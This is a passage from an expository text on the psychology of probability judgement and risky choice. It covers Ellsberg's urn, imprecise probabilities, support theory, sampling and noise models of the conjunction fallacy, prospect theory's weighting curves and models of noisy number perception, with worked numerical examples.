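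How people use the word "possible" gives Fox some support. Kent wanted to reserve it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Most of Wark's analysts did give it a number, usually 50 percent, but Wark recorded any range as its midpoint, so an answer of "10 to 90" also counted as 50. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people's answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50 percent. Perhaps some people take it to mean "we can't rule it out" and others "I have no idea".

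People also combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) reports that when two advisers both gave a stock a 60 to 69 percent chance of rising, most listeners settled on the same range. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many listeners concluded that it was more likely than either adviser had said. They may have treated each adviser's words as separate evidence, as Fox would expect. But "rather likely" also has no clear upper limit, so listeners could raise their estimate without contradicting either adviser.

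### Ellsberg's urn

Words leave it unclear how vague a belief is, whereas a range gives the vagueness definite limits. The best-known argument that some beliefs need a range comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball at random, and you can bet on its colour:

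| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know: 30 in 90 for red, and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

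No single probability function fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours, and let the utility of $100 be 1 and of $0 be 0. The expected utility of each bet is then the probability of winning it. Preferring red to black implies that r > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, a contradiction. This result doesn't depend on r being 1/3, and changing the shape of the utility curve doesn't remove the contradiction, because there are only two prizes.

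The choices also violate one of Savage's axioms. Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet you take, so under the axiom it should not affect your preference. A defender of Savage can say that people are making a mistake, or that they suspect the experimenter of filling the urn to make them lose. A suspicious person could assign black a different probability in each choice, which would remove the contradiction. But many people would make the same choices even if they trusted the experimenter, and Ellsberg thought those choices could be reasonable.

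### Beliefs as ranges

An imprecise probability represents a belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probabilities of black and yellow could each be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The probability of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, because every extra black ball means one fewer yellow ball. A person therefore needs to know how the ranges depend on each other, as well as the range for each colour.

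The philosopher Henry Kyburg, in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, argues that precise probabilities can imply more knowledge than anybody has. Suppose you know nothing about the balls in an urn. You give a probability of 0.01 to the first ball being purple, and 0.02 to the second being purple if the first is. You also think the order of the draws doesn't affect the probabilities. To be consistent, you must then be at least 99 percent sure that no more than 11 percent of the balls will be purple in the long run.

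The reason is that your two numbers determine both the average and the spread of your beliefs about the long-run share of purple balls. The average is 0.01. The chance that both balls are purple is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the variance is 0.0002 − 0.01² = 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a value ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100, and ten standard deviations above 0.01 is 0.11. You are therefore at least 99% sure that the share is below 0.11, without having looked inside the urn. Somebody who used a wide range would avoid this.

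Choosing with ranges of probability requires a new rule. One cautious rule is to calculate each option's lowest expected utility across the range and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. It fits Ellsberg's choices of red over black, and of black or yellow over red or yellow. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, compared with 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow.

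The rule also applies when the pathologist can say only that the chance of Hodgkin's disease is between 5 and 15 percent. Treating is worth between 0.943 and 0.948, and waiting between 0.910 and 0.970, so the cautious choice is to treat. But the rule depends only on the worst case. If the range were 0 to 10 percent, it would still lead to treatment, although waiting would be better at every probability below 9 percent.

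Kyburg prefers a weaker rule, which eliminates an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. The rule eliminates waiting if the range is 10 to 30 percent, but eliminates neither option if the range is 5 to 15 percent. Kyburg suggests that this may be "as far as rationality alone takes us", and that the rest depends on the details of each decision.

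### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that decision rules for probability ranges permit foolish sequences of choices. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow between 0.1 and 0.8, and cares only about money. She knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. On the first, she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. On the second, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

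If the probability of rain is p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which ranges from −5 to 12.50. The second is worth 25p − 10, which ranges from −7.50 to 10. Kyburg's rule allows Ann to refuse each bet, and the cautious rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires her to refuse both. She then misses the $5 she was certain to gain by taking both. Someone with a single probability can't make this mistake, because it makes sense to refuse the first bet only if p is at least 0.6, and the second only if p is at most 0.4.

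One reply is that Ann should apply her rule to the whole sequence. Taking both bets beats refusing both at every probability in her range, so she may not plan to refuse both, even under Kyburg's rule. Elga objects that once Ann has refused the first bet, she has the same beliefs and the same money at stake in the second as someone who was never offered the first. If that person may refuse the second bet, Elga sees no reason why Ann may not. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) answer in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* that his argument relies on overly strong assumptions about rational choice, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions.

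Ann could also keep her range but act on a single number from it. Budescu and Wallsten assume that people do something similar, keeping an opinion vague for as long as they can and narrowing it, perhaps to a point, when they have to act. This protects Ann only if she uses the same number for both bets. If she uses 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, each bet appears to lose $2.50 on average, and she refuses both. So Elga's argument gives her a good reason to be consistent within a set of related decisions, but it doesn't show that her evidence about the weather supports a single number.

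### Beliefs about descriptions

Words and ranges change how a person represents the strength of a belief. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a change in what the belief is about. Probability theory assigns numbers to events, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In their *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions. The judged probability that description A is true rather than description B is

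P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A), the support for A, measures how strong the evidence for A seems. Describing an event in more detail can increase its support, because the details remind people of possibilities that they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid.

Suppose a pathologist's support for Hodgkin's disease is 1 and her support for "a benign infection" is 9. Her judged probability of Hodgkin's is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and treatment is the better choice. Now suppose her form lists "mononucleosis, toxoplasmosis, cat-scratch disease or another benign infection", and her support for this longer description is 12. Her judged probability of Hodgkin's drops to 1/(1 + 12), or about 0.08, and waiting becomes the better choice, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

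Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. The students gave "natural causes" an average of 58 percent. They gave heart disease 22 percent, cancer 18 percent and other natural causes 33 percent, a total of 73 percent for the same deaths. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Donald Redelmeier and colleagues, 1995) found a similar effect in doctors. Doctors who were given a case of abdominal pain and a list of two diagnoses assigned 50 percent to "none of the above". Other doctors saw a list that also named three more diagnoses, and they assigned a total of 69 percent to the same possibilities, counting those three and whatever remained.

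In these experiments, researchers added up separate judgements. Support theory also predicts that a single probability judgement will not fall when an event's description names some of the possibilities. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that it can fall. Their participants gave an average probability of 55 percent to death from "disease", but only 40 percent to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". Naming typical diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, made little difference.

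Another result conflicts with the formula, which implies that P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1. In *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999) asked about subjects few people know anything about, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point. They told participants that the two were not equal, but the average probabilities for the two answers still added up to less than 1. People seem to have noticed how little evidence they had for the answer they were asked to judge, and forgotten that they had just as little for the other.

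Support theory is right that descriptions affect judged probability, but sometimes wrong about the direction of the effect. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret a category through its typical members. "Disease" already brings cancer and heart disease to mind, so naming them adds little, while naming pneumonia and cirrhosis draws attention to weaker examples.

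## Judging uncertain events by scenarios and samples

Support theory turns the strength of evidence into a probability, but it doesn't explain how people judge that strength. Henrion and Druzdzel listened to people make such judgments about the sneezing man, whom they called Harry. After Harry notices the paw prints, which suggest a cat allergy instead of a cold, he hears a small dog barking in the next room. Most participants thought the barking made a cold more likely again.

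### Explaining Harry's sneeze

Some participants followed the effect of each clue from one fact to the next. The barking means there is a dog. The dog could have left the paw prints, so they are weaker evidence of a cat. If there is probably no cat, Harry is probably not having an allergic reaction, and a cold becomes a better explanation of the sneeze.

More participants compared a few scenarios, each a complete and usually causal story. In one, Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and the dog left the prints. In another, he has no cold and a cat is making him sneeze.

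For their explanation program, Henrion and Druzdzel put numbers on every link in the problem:

- Before any clues, the probability of a cold is 0.08, of a cat 0.1 and of a dog 0.1.
- A cat causes an allergic reaction with probability 0.8.
- A cold causes sneezing with probability 0.9, and so does an allergic reaction.
- A cat leaves paw prints with probability 0.5, a dog does so with probability 0.5, and something else does so with probability 0.1.
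- A dog barks with probability 0.5.

The causes work independently, and nothing else causes sneezing or barking. An allergic reaction therefore has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If Harry has both a cold and an allergic reaction, he sneezes unless both causes fail, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The probability that he sneezes and has a cold, and the probability that he sneezes and has none, are

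cold: 0.08 × (0.08 × 0.99 + 0.92 × 0.90) = 0.0726

no cold: 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.0662

The probability of a cold, given the sneeze, is 0.0726 / (0.0726 + 0.0662) = 0.52.

Paw prints have a probability of about 0.57 if there is a cat and 0.145 if there isn't. They favour a cat by four to one, and the probability of a cold falls to 0.27. Once Harry knows that there is a dog, he would expect paw prints anyway, with probability 0.775 if there is also a cat and 0.55 if there isn't. The prints now favour a cat by only 1.4 to one, and the probability of a cold rises to 0.45. (The paper gives 0.44, apparently because it adds up rounded figures.)

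Someone who compared only two stories, "a cold and no cat" and "no cold and a cat allergy", would get close to these answers:

| What Harry knows | Exact probability of a cold | Two stories only |
|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Sneezing and paw prints | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Sneezing, paw prints and barking | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The two-story answers are slightly low because they leave out the chance that Harry has a cold in a house with a cat. Tracing the clues one by one also gives the right direction for every change, but not its size. Harry can't use it to work out whether the barking brings the probability of a cold back to 0.45 or only to 0.28.

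Comparing stories can give a badly wrong estimate when a likely story is missing. Suppose Harry never thinks of the story in which he has a cold, there is no cat and the dog left the prints. Every remaining story in which he has a cold also includes a cat, so his estimate of the probability that he has a cold drops from 0.45 to about 0.11.

### Imagining cases and counting them

Comparing scenarios still requires some sense of how much more likely one is than another. One suggestion is that the mind produces more likely scenarios more often, so a person can judge probability by counting. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) gives the example of a visitor to a village fair who wonders whether she can knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. She can remember earlier throws or imagine new ones, and count the successes.

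If she thinks of a single throw, and it succeeds, simple counting gives a probability of 1. That is far too confident. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, calculated that more than 25,000 cases were needed to be practically certain of getting within 0.02 of the right answer. Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for having so few cases, using the formula

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

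where N is the number of cases that come to mind, S is the number in which the event happens, and b is a positive number. The correction has the same effect as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures. If b is 1, one success in one throw gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Setting b to 1 means initially assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A smaller b means expecting rates near 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic value of 0.27 from how often British English uses phrases for high, middling and low probabilities.

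The added cases pull estimates towards one half. With eight cases and b = 1, an event with a true probability of p gets an average estimate of (8p + 1) / 10. An event with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.82 on average, one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.18, and one with a probability of 0.5 still gets 0.5. People's actual estimates tend to avoid the extremes in this way.

The correction can help or harm the choice between treating and waiting. Suppose a pathologist recalls eight patients with similar tissue, and one in ten such patients has Hodgkin's disease. There is a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight had it. Simple counting would then give a probability of 0, and she would wait, although treatment is better whenever the probability is above 1/11. The corrected estimate is (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.1, so she would treat. But with eight cases the corrected estimate can't fall below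 0.1, so she would treat however rare the disease was. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows what she is judging could use a better correction than a single all-purpose one.

The correction also makes estimates inconsistent. After imagining one throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, the visitor gives "hit" a probability of 2/3, "hit and knocked off" 2/3, and "hit but not knocked off" 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues reply that different cases come to mind each time a person considers a question, so even simple counting would give inconsistent answers, and the correction at least makes each answer more accurate.

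Sampling could also explain why people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less probable than death from "disease". Naming these diseases may direct people's search towards causes of death that are harder to bring to mind.

### Misread memories

An older model attributes the pull towards one half to mistakes. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate probabilities by counting remembered cases, but misread each one with a small probability d. A few successes count as failures, and a few failures as successes. If an event is rare, there are more failures to misread, so the count comes out too high. The average estimate is

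(1 − 2d) × p + d

With d = 0.1, this is 0.8p + 0.1, which is also what the Bayesian sampler gives for eight cases and b = 1. The two models give the same average estimates whenever d = b / (N + 2b), even though the Bayesian sampler describes a sensible correction and the other model describes a faulty memory.

Costello and Watts tested their model with a sum in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that

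P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Misreading shrinks all four probabilities by the same factor and adds d to each. The sum adds two of them and subtracts the other two, so the added errors cancel. The researchers asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland, using 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold". With probabilities on a scale of 0 to 100, the sum averaged 0.66, although individual results varied widely. In a second experiment it averaged −3.90, and another sum that should be zero averaged 3.82, so each missed zero by nearly four points even though the average of the two was almost exactly zero.

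The models differ on how people judge conditional probabilities, such as the probability of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people pick out the icy days from memory, misreading some, and then misread some of the frosty ones. In the Bayesian sampler, they imagine icy days directly and count the frosty ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the models on four sums devised by Costello, Watts and others. The sums should average zero under the noise model, but under the Bayesian sampler they should be positive for related events that are rare, such as "icy" and "frosty", and negative for related events that are common, such as "normal" and "typical". Of the eight results from 59 participants, seven differed reliably from zero in the direction Zhu and colleagues had predicted.

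Their model also gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants. The evidence from the spread of each person's answers was mixed. In their second experiment, the noise model fitted more people, provided that it was allowed sample sizes of 24 or more.

### Linda the bank teller

In the first Irish weather experiment, participants rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts in 49 percent of their answers about combinations. The combination can't be more likely, because every cloudy and cold day is also a cold day. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

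Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the conjunction fallacy famous in 1983 with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80 percent of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

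Perhaps participants took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Costello and Watts review experiments that rule this out by offering that reading as a separate option or by having people bet on the answers. The rate of the fallacy fell to between 10 and 50 percent. Asking how many women in a group of women like Linda are bank tellers also reduces the fallacy but doesn't eliminate it.

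Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people also commit the fallacy when they bet on future events or answer questions about imaginary aliens, of whom they have no typical example. They even commit it when the combined statements are about two different people, such as "Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist."

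Under the noise model, the fallacy can occur by chance. If "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" have similar probabilities, random errors will sometimes put them in the wrong order. In the simplest version of the model, this happens at most half the time. To explain higher rates, Costello and Watts later assumed that people misread combinations more often than single events. Zhu and colleagues assume instead that people imagine fewer cases of a combination, because each one takes more work to check.

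Suppose that 5 percent of the women who come to mind as similar to Linda are bank tellers, and 4 percent are feminist bank tellers. With b = 1, eight cases for the single description and four for the combination, the average estimates are

bank teller: (8 × 0.05 + 1) / 10 = 0.14

feminist bank teller: (4 × 0.04 + 1) / 6 = 0.19

The smaller sample moves the estimate for the combination further towards one half, and above the estimate for the single event. If both probabilities were above one half, the same process would lower the estimate for the combination and make the fallacy less likely. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, point to evidence that people commit the fallacy in that range too.

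Some conjunction fallacies may occur because some examples come to mind more easily than others. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, and people gave higher numbers for them, even though every such word also has "n" as its sixth letter.

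### Splitting the difference

In *Naive Probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) propose that people judge a one-off event, such as whether Apple will make a profit this year, without counting cases. Someone might know that most well-managed companies are profitable, and picture a few of them, three profitable and one not. This picture sets a pointer on a mental line that runs from "impossible" to "certain" in only about eight divisions, and the pointer goes to the sixth. Apple is also an innovator, and some innovators are profitable, which sets a second pointer at the fourth division. The person moves the two pointers towards each other until they meet at the fifth, and concludes that a profit is "likely".

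According to this theory, people use the same rough averaging to judge how likely two events are to happen together. If one event seems likely and the other unlikely, they judge the combination to be somewhere in between, and therefore more probable than the unlikely event alone. A more deliberate system can convert the pointer's position into a number and do arithmetic, such as multiplying two probabilities.

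Khemlani and colleagues asked 42 people about 16 pairs of real possibilities, such as a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon in the next decade and a substantial fall in terrorist activity. Each person estimated the probability of each event and of both happening. When people estimated the probability of both first, 61 percent of the sets of answers were inconsistent with probability theory, compared with 46 percent when they estimated it last. People were also more likely to give roughly the product of the two separate probabilities when they had already estimated those. Their paper *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012) reports that people make the same kind of error when they answer in words.

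The evidence for averaging itself is less clear. Two thirds of the participants gave the combination a probability between those of its separate events at least half the time. But the average estimate for the combinations was 29 percent, below the averages of 38 and 37 percent for the separate events, so many of the answers must have come from another method. The theory fits the data best if it predicts an average for the inconsistent answers and a product for the rest, but then the prediction is chosen after seeing the answer.

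Averaging weakens the argument from Costello and Watts's sum. They say that people who used rules of thumb would have no reason to make errors that cancel. But Khemlani and colleagues think people average for "A or B" as well as for "A and B". If so, the two averages add up to P(A) + P(B) and the sum is exactly zero, so people could pass the test without following probability theory.

Other results count against averaging. If people averaged, they would commit the fallacy with almost every combination, but for many combinations they rarely do. Random errors in the averages would prevent some of the fallacies, so the people with the noisiest estimates should commit the fewest, but Costello and Watts found that they committed the most.

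### Forecasts of the 2020 election

The Linda problem alone isn't enough to tell which account is right. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that even a trivial model with two mental states can reproduce it. *The samplr package* reports that sampling models show the same general pattern as people, but for the same reason this is only weak support for sampling. A better test is to ask each person for many related probabilities and check how they fit together.

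Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans to each estimate 78 probabilities about whether Biden or Trump would win particular states. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 of them. In 58.5 percent of the judgements about combinations, people committed the conjunction fallacy, rating the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts. In about a fifth of all the judgements about combinations, they rated the combination as more likely than both of its parts. Averaging can't produce this last result, because an average is never higher than both numbers.

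People's estimates of the probabilities that Biden and Trump would each win a state should have added up to about 1, but the sums were off by 0.25 on average. Huang and colleagues found that people systematically overestimated the probabilities, whereas random errors would have put the sums both above and below 1. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler predicts this overestimation for a pair of opposite outcomes.

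People did worse when they judged all four ways two states could go. The four probabilities should add up to 1, but people's totals were off by 1.25 on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts totals above 1 here because it pulls four mostly small probabilities towards one half. But with b no higher than 1, its average total can't exceed 1.67, even if people imagine only one case for each question, so random scatter would have to account for the rest of the error.

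Huang and colleagues explain the answers with a model that uses mathematics from quantum theory, in which answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Someone who first thinks of Linda as a feminist may find it easier to imagine her as a feminist bank teller. The model also includes noisy sampling, and it predicted the election answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. The earlier weather experiments may have made people look more consistent than they usually are, because they asked about cloudy, cold days, which everyone has seen many times, and not about a new event like this election.

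### Does sampling replace probabilities?

Zhu and colleagues say that the brain "does not represent, or calculate with, probabilities". Sampling therefore replaces probabilities at Marr's level of representation, because the pathologist stores memories of patients rather than the number 0.1. At Marr's computational level, which describes what the mind computes, sampling approximates probabilities. If one in ten of the cases that come to her mind is Hodgkin's disease, that rate serves as her credence, and her estimate will get closer to it as she considers more cases.

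Someone who relies on a stored number should make the same choice each time, unless something else varies, while someone who samples will sometimes draw unusual cases and choose differently. When one of two responses is correct 70 percent of the time, people often choose it only about 70 percent of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. They would do this if they imagined one case and acted on it. They also choose the better response more often when the rewards are higher, as we would expect if higher rewards lead them to imagine more cases.

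*Noise in Cognition* (2025) extends this idea to other biases, such as the influence of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate. In each case, the brain roughly follows probability theory but works with too few samples. One difficulty is that people could avoid the conjunction fallacy by using the same sample for both questions, since every feminist bank teller they imagined would also count as a bank teller. Huang and colleagues think it would be wasteful to draw a new sample for the second question, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of the cases they imagined.

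The Bayesian sampler's correction may not be the most rational one. Zhu and colleagues describe an alternative that is about as easy to calculate and would make people's estimates consistent on average, but it doesn't fit the data. They suggest that people use the cruder correction because everyday questions are ambiguous and it is simpler to treat them all alike.

Sampling also can't account for very small probabilities. Some of the probabilities in Pathfinder were around one in a million. Even with b = 0.27, an expert would have to imagine about 270,000 cases, none of them showing the feature, to produce an estimate that low. Anyone who gives such a figure must be relying on something else, such as a published frequency or knowledge of what causes what.

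## How people perceive the size of payoffs and probabilities

People may give a probability more or less weight than its actual value, even when they know it exactly. Many people will pay more than $10 for a 10 percent chance of $100, but less than $90 for a 90 percent chance. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory around patterns like this. They published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992.

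### Two curves and a weighted sum

Prospect theory replaces each of the two numbers in the expected-utility formula with a curve. The first curve gives the value of a gain or loss, measured from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates were

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

With an exponent below 1, each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain, a pattern psychologists call loss aversion.

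The second curve turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 18.6% | 42.1% | 71.2% | 91.2% |

A weight describes how much an outcome's probability affects a choice, not how likely the person thinks the outcome is. Someone can know that a lottery ticket has a 1 percent chance of winning and still choose as if the chance were 5.5 percent.

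On this account, a 10 percent chance of $100 has a value of 0.186 × 100^0.88 = 10.7, the same as a certain $15. A 90 percent chance of $100 is worth about the same as a certain $68. If the same weights apply to losses, a person will pay $15 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $100, which is more than the expected loss of $10, but will pay only $68 to avoid a 90 percent chance, which is less than the expected loss of $90. People therefore seek risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

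Prospect theory hardly changes the expected-utility calculation. A person who followed it exactly would still represent each outcome's value and weight as real numbers, multiply each value by its weight, and add up the products. As a theory of how people represent decisions, it is therefore closer to expected utility than a theory of words or scenarios is.

The curves can still change a decision a great deal. In the 1992 version, when an option has a better and a worse outcome and both are gains, the better one gets the weight the curve assigns to its probability, and the worse one gets the rest. Suppose the patient in the Hodgkin's case counts all four outcomes as gains, with the values in the original table. Treatment raises the value of her worse outcome by 0.50 and lowers the value of her better one by 0.05, so she is indifferent when the better outcome has a weight of 10/11, or 0.909.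 The curve gives it that weight when its probability is about 99 percent. She will therefore want treatment if the chance of Hodgkin's disease is above roughly 1 percent, although the expected-utility threshold is 9 percent. Her doctor needs to know whether she would stand by this caution or want it corrected as a distortion, and can't tell from the curves alone.

### A noisy sense of number

One explanation of the curves is that people perceive quantities imprecisely. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) applies this idea to sums of money. It starts from experiments in which people judge, without counting, which of two clouds has more dots. Accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so comparing 10 dots with 12 is about as hard as comparing 100 with 120. This would happen if the brain represented each number by a magnitude code,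 a signal based on the number's logarithm plus random noise of a constant size, because equal ratios are equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

People may perceive even numerals such as "$12" imprecisely, though this is less obvious. They take longer to say which of two numerals is larger when the two are closer on a roughly logarithmic scale. Electrical recordings from the scalp show that the brain's response to "3" is more like its response to "4" than to "5". Some patients who cannot do simple arithmetic after a brain injury can still make fairly good approximate judgements. Khaw and colleagues infer that people hold an exact symbol and a rough sense of its size at the same time. People don't need the rough sense to choose $22 over $20, but they may rely on it to judge whether an even chance of $22 is better than a certain $10.

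### From noise to caution

The model concerns a choice between a certain sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. It has four steps.

1. The brain registers each sum as its logarithm plus noise. The signal for X is r(X) = log X + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation ν. The signal for C works in the same way, with its own noise.
2. The person has expectations about what sums are likely. The logarithms of these sums are normally distributed around a typical value μ with standard deviation σ.
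3. The person combines signal and expectation by Bayes' rule. The best estimate of log X is μ + β × (r(X) − μ), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²). Since β is less than 1, the estimate lies between the signal and the typical value. This is sensible, because an unusually high signal is more likely to come from a moderate sum with upward noise than from a huge sum with downward noise.
4. The person takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X, in dollars, is greater than the estimate of C. The typical value cancels out, leaving the rule: gamble if r(X) − r(C) > (1/β) × log(1/p).

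The difference between the two signals varies from one occasion to the next, with mean log(X/C) and standard deviation √2 × ν. The probability of taking the gamble is therefore

Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/β) × log(1/p)] / (√2 × ν) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people an even chance of winning various sums for a stake of 5 cents. Khaw and colleagues fit one person's choices with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, which gives β = 0.93. A prize of 10 cents is twice the stake, but on average it seems only 2^0.93 = 1.91 times as large. Half of that is 0.95, so a fair bet looks slightly bad. The formula gives these chances of accepting:

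| Prize | 9 cents | 10 cents | 11 cents | 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting | 6% | 31% | 68% | 91% |

The person is equally likely to accept or refuse when the prize is 5 × 2^(1/0.93), or about 10.5 cents. (The paper gives 10.7, probably because it rounds σ and ν.) In the model, the person is trying to end up with as much money as possible, though an observer would call them risk-averse. The same shrinking makes them risk-seeking with losses. They would choose a 50 percent chance of losing 10 cents over a certain loss of 5 cents 69 percent of the time, because half of a 10-cent loss seems smaller to them than a 5-cent loss.

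The typical choices also fit somebody who perceives money perfectly and has a utility of x^0.93, much like the value curve in prospect theory. As with Zynda's scale, two different descriptions of the mind fit the same choices, but here they imply different behavior when the noise changes. More noise should leave a fixed utility curve unchanged but make a noisy perceiver more erratic and more cautious. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more averse to risk when they had a second mental task, which fits the noisy perceiver better.

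### Twenty students and a 58 percent chance

The noise model also avoids a problem with using the diminishing utility of wealth to explain caution over small sums. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. In the noise model, people need the same small percentage of extra compensation at every scale, so someone can refuse a slightly favourable bet over 5 cents and still accept an excellent one over $1,000.

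To test this, Khaw and colleagues had 20 Columbia University students each make several hundred choices between a guaranteed sum and a 58 percent chance of a prize. The guaranteed sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was one to four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers so the students would be less tempted to do exact arithmetic, and they repeated each choice in random order to see how often a student changed their mind.

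The noise model predicts that how often students accept the gamble depends only on the ratio of the prize to the certain sum. Plotted against that ratio, the acceptance curves for the six certain sums nearly coincided, except that the curve for $31.40 was flatter. For 19 of the 20 students, a comparison that penalized extra flexibility favoured a single curve over six separate ones. The noise model also fitted much better than the usual alternative, in which people compute expected utilities exactly and then add a random error. Students whose choices were more random tended to be more cautious, as expected if the same noise causes both.

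The rule about ratios probably has limits. When Charles Holt and Susan Laury raised real stakes into the hundreds of dollars, people became more averse to risk. Khaw and colleagues can accept this result, because extra wealth may well be worth less to a person when the sums are large. In that case, noise explains only part of people's caution.

The 2021 model also assumes that people know the probability exactly, which was reasonable when the probability was always 58 percent. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), the same three economists add noise to how people perceive probabilities. People who are unsure whether a chance is 10 or 20 percent lean towards the middle of the range they expect, so they overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

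Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Granularity Helps Explain Seemingly Irrational Features of Human Decision Making*, also attribute the weighting curve to limited precision. They suppose that people sort probabilities into coarse grains. Frequencies in a sample vary less when the true probability is near 0 or 1, so people can distinguish 1 from 5 percent more easily than 50 from 54. If every distinguishable step added the same weight, the weight of a probability p would be (2/π) × arcsin(√p). That gives a weight of 20 percent for a probability of 10 percent, close to the 18.6 in prospect theory. But it gives weights of 50 and 80 percent for probabilities of 50 and 90 percent, where prospect theory has 42.1 and 71.2, so coarse perception may explain the shape of the curve but not why most of it lies so low.

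### Precision where it is needed

In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin model the noise in how people perceive payoffs as depending on the payoffs they expect to see. According to the principle of efficient coding, a brain with limited capacity should be most precise about the values it encounters most often. If all the sums in an experiment lie in a narrow range, the brain can spread its limited number of distinguishable signals over that range and tell similar sums apart more reliably.

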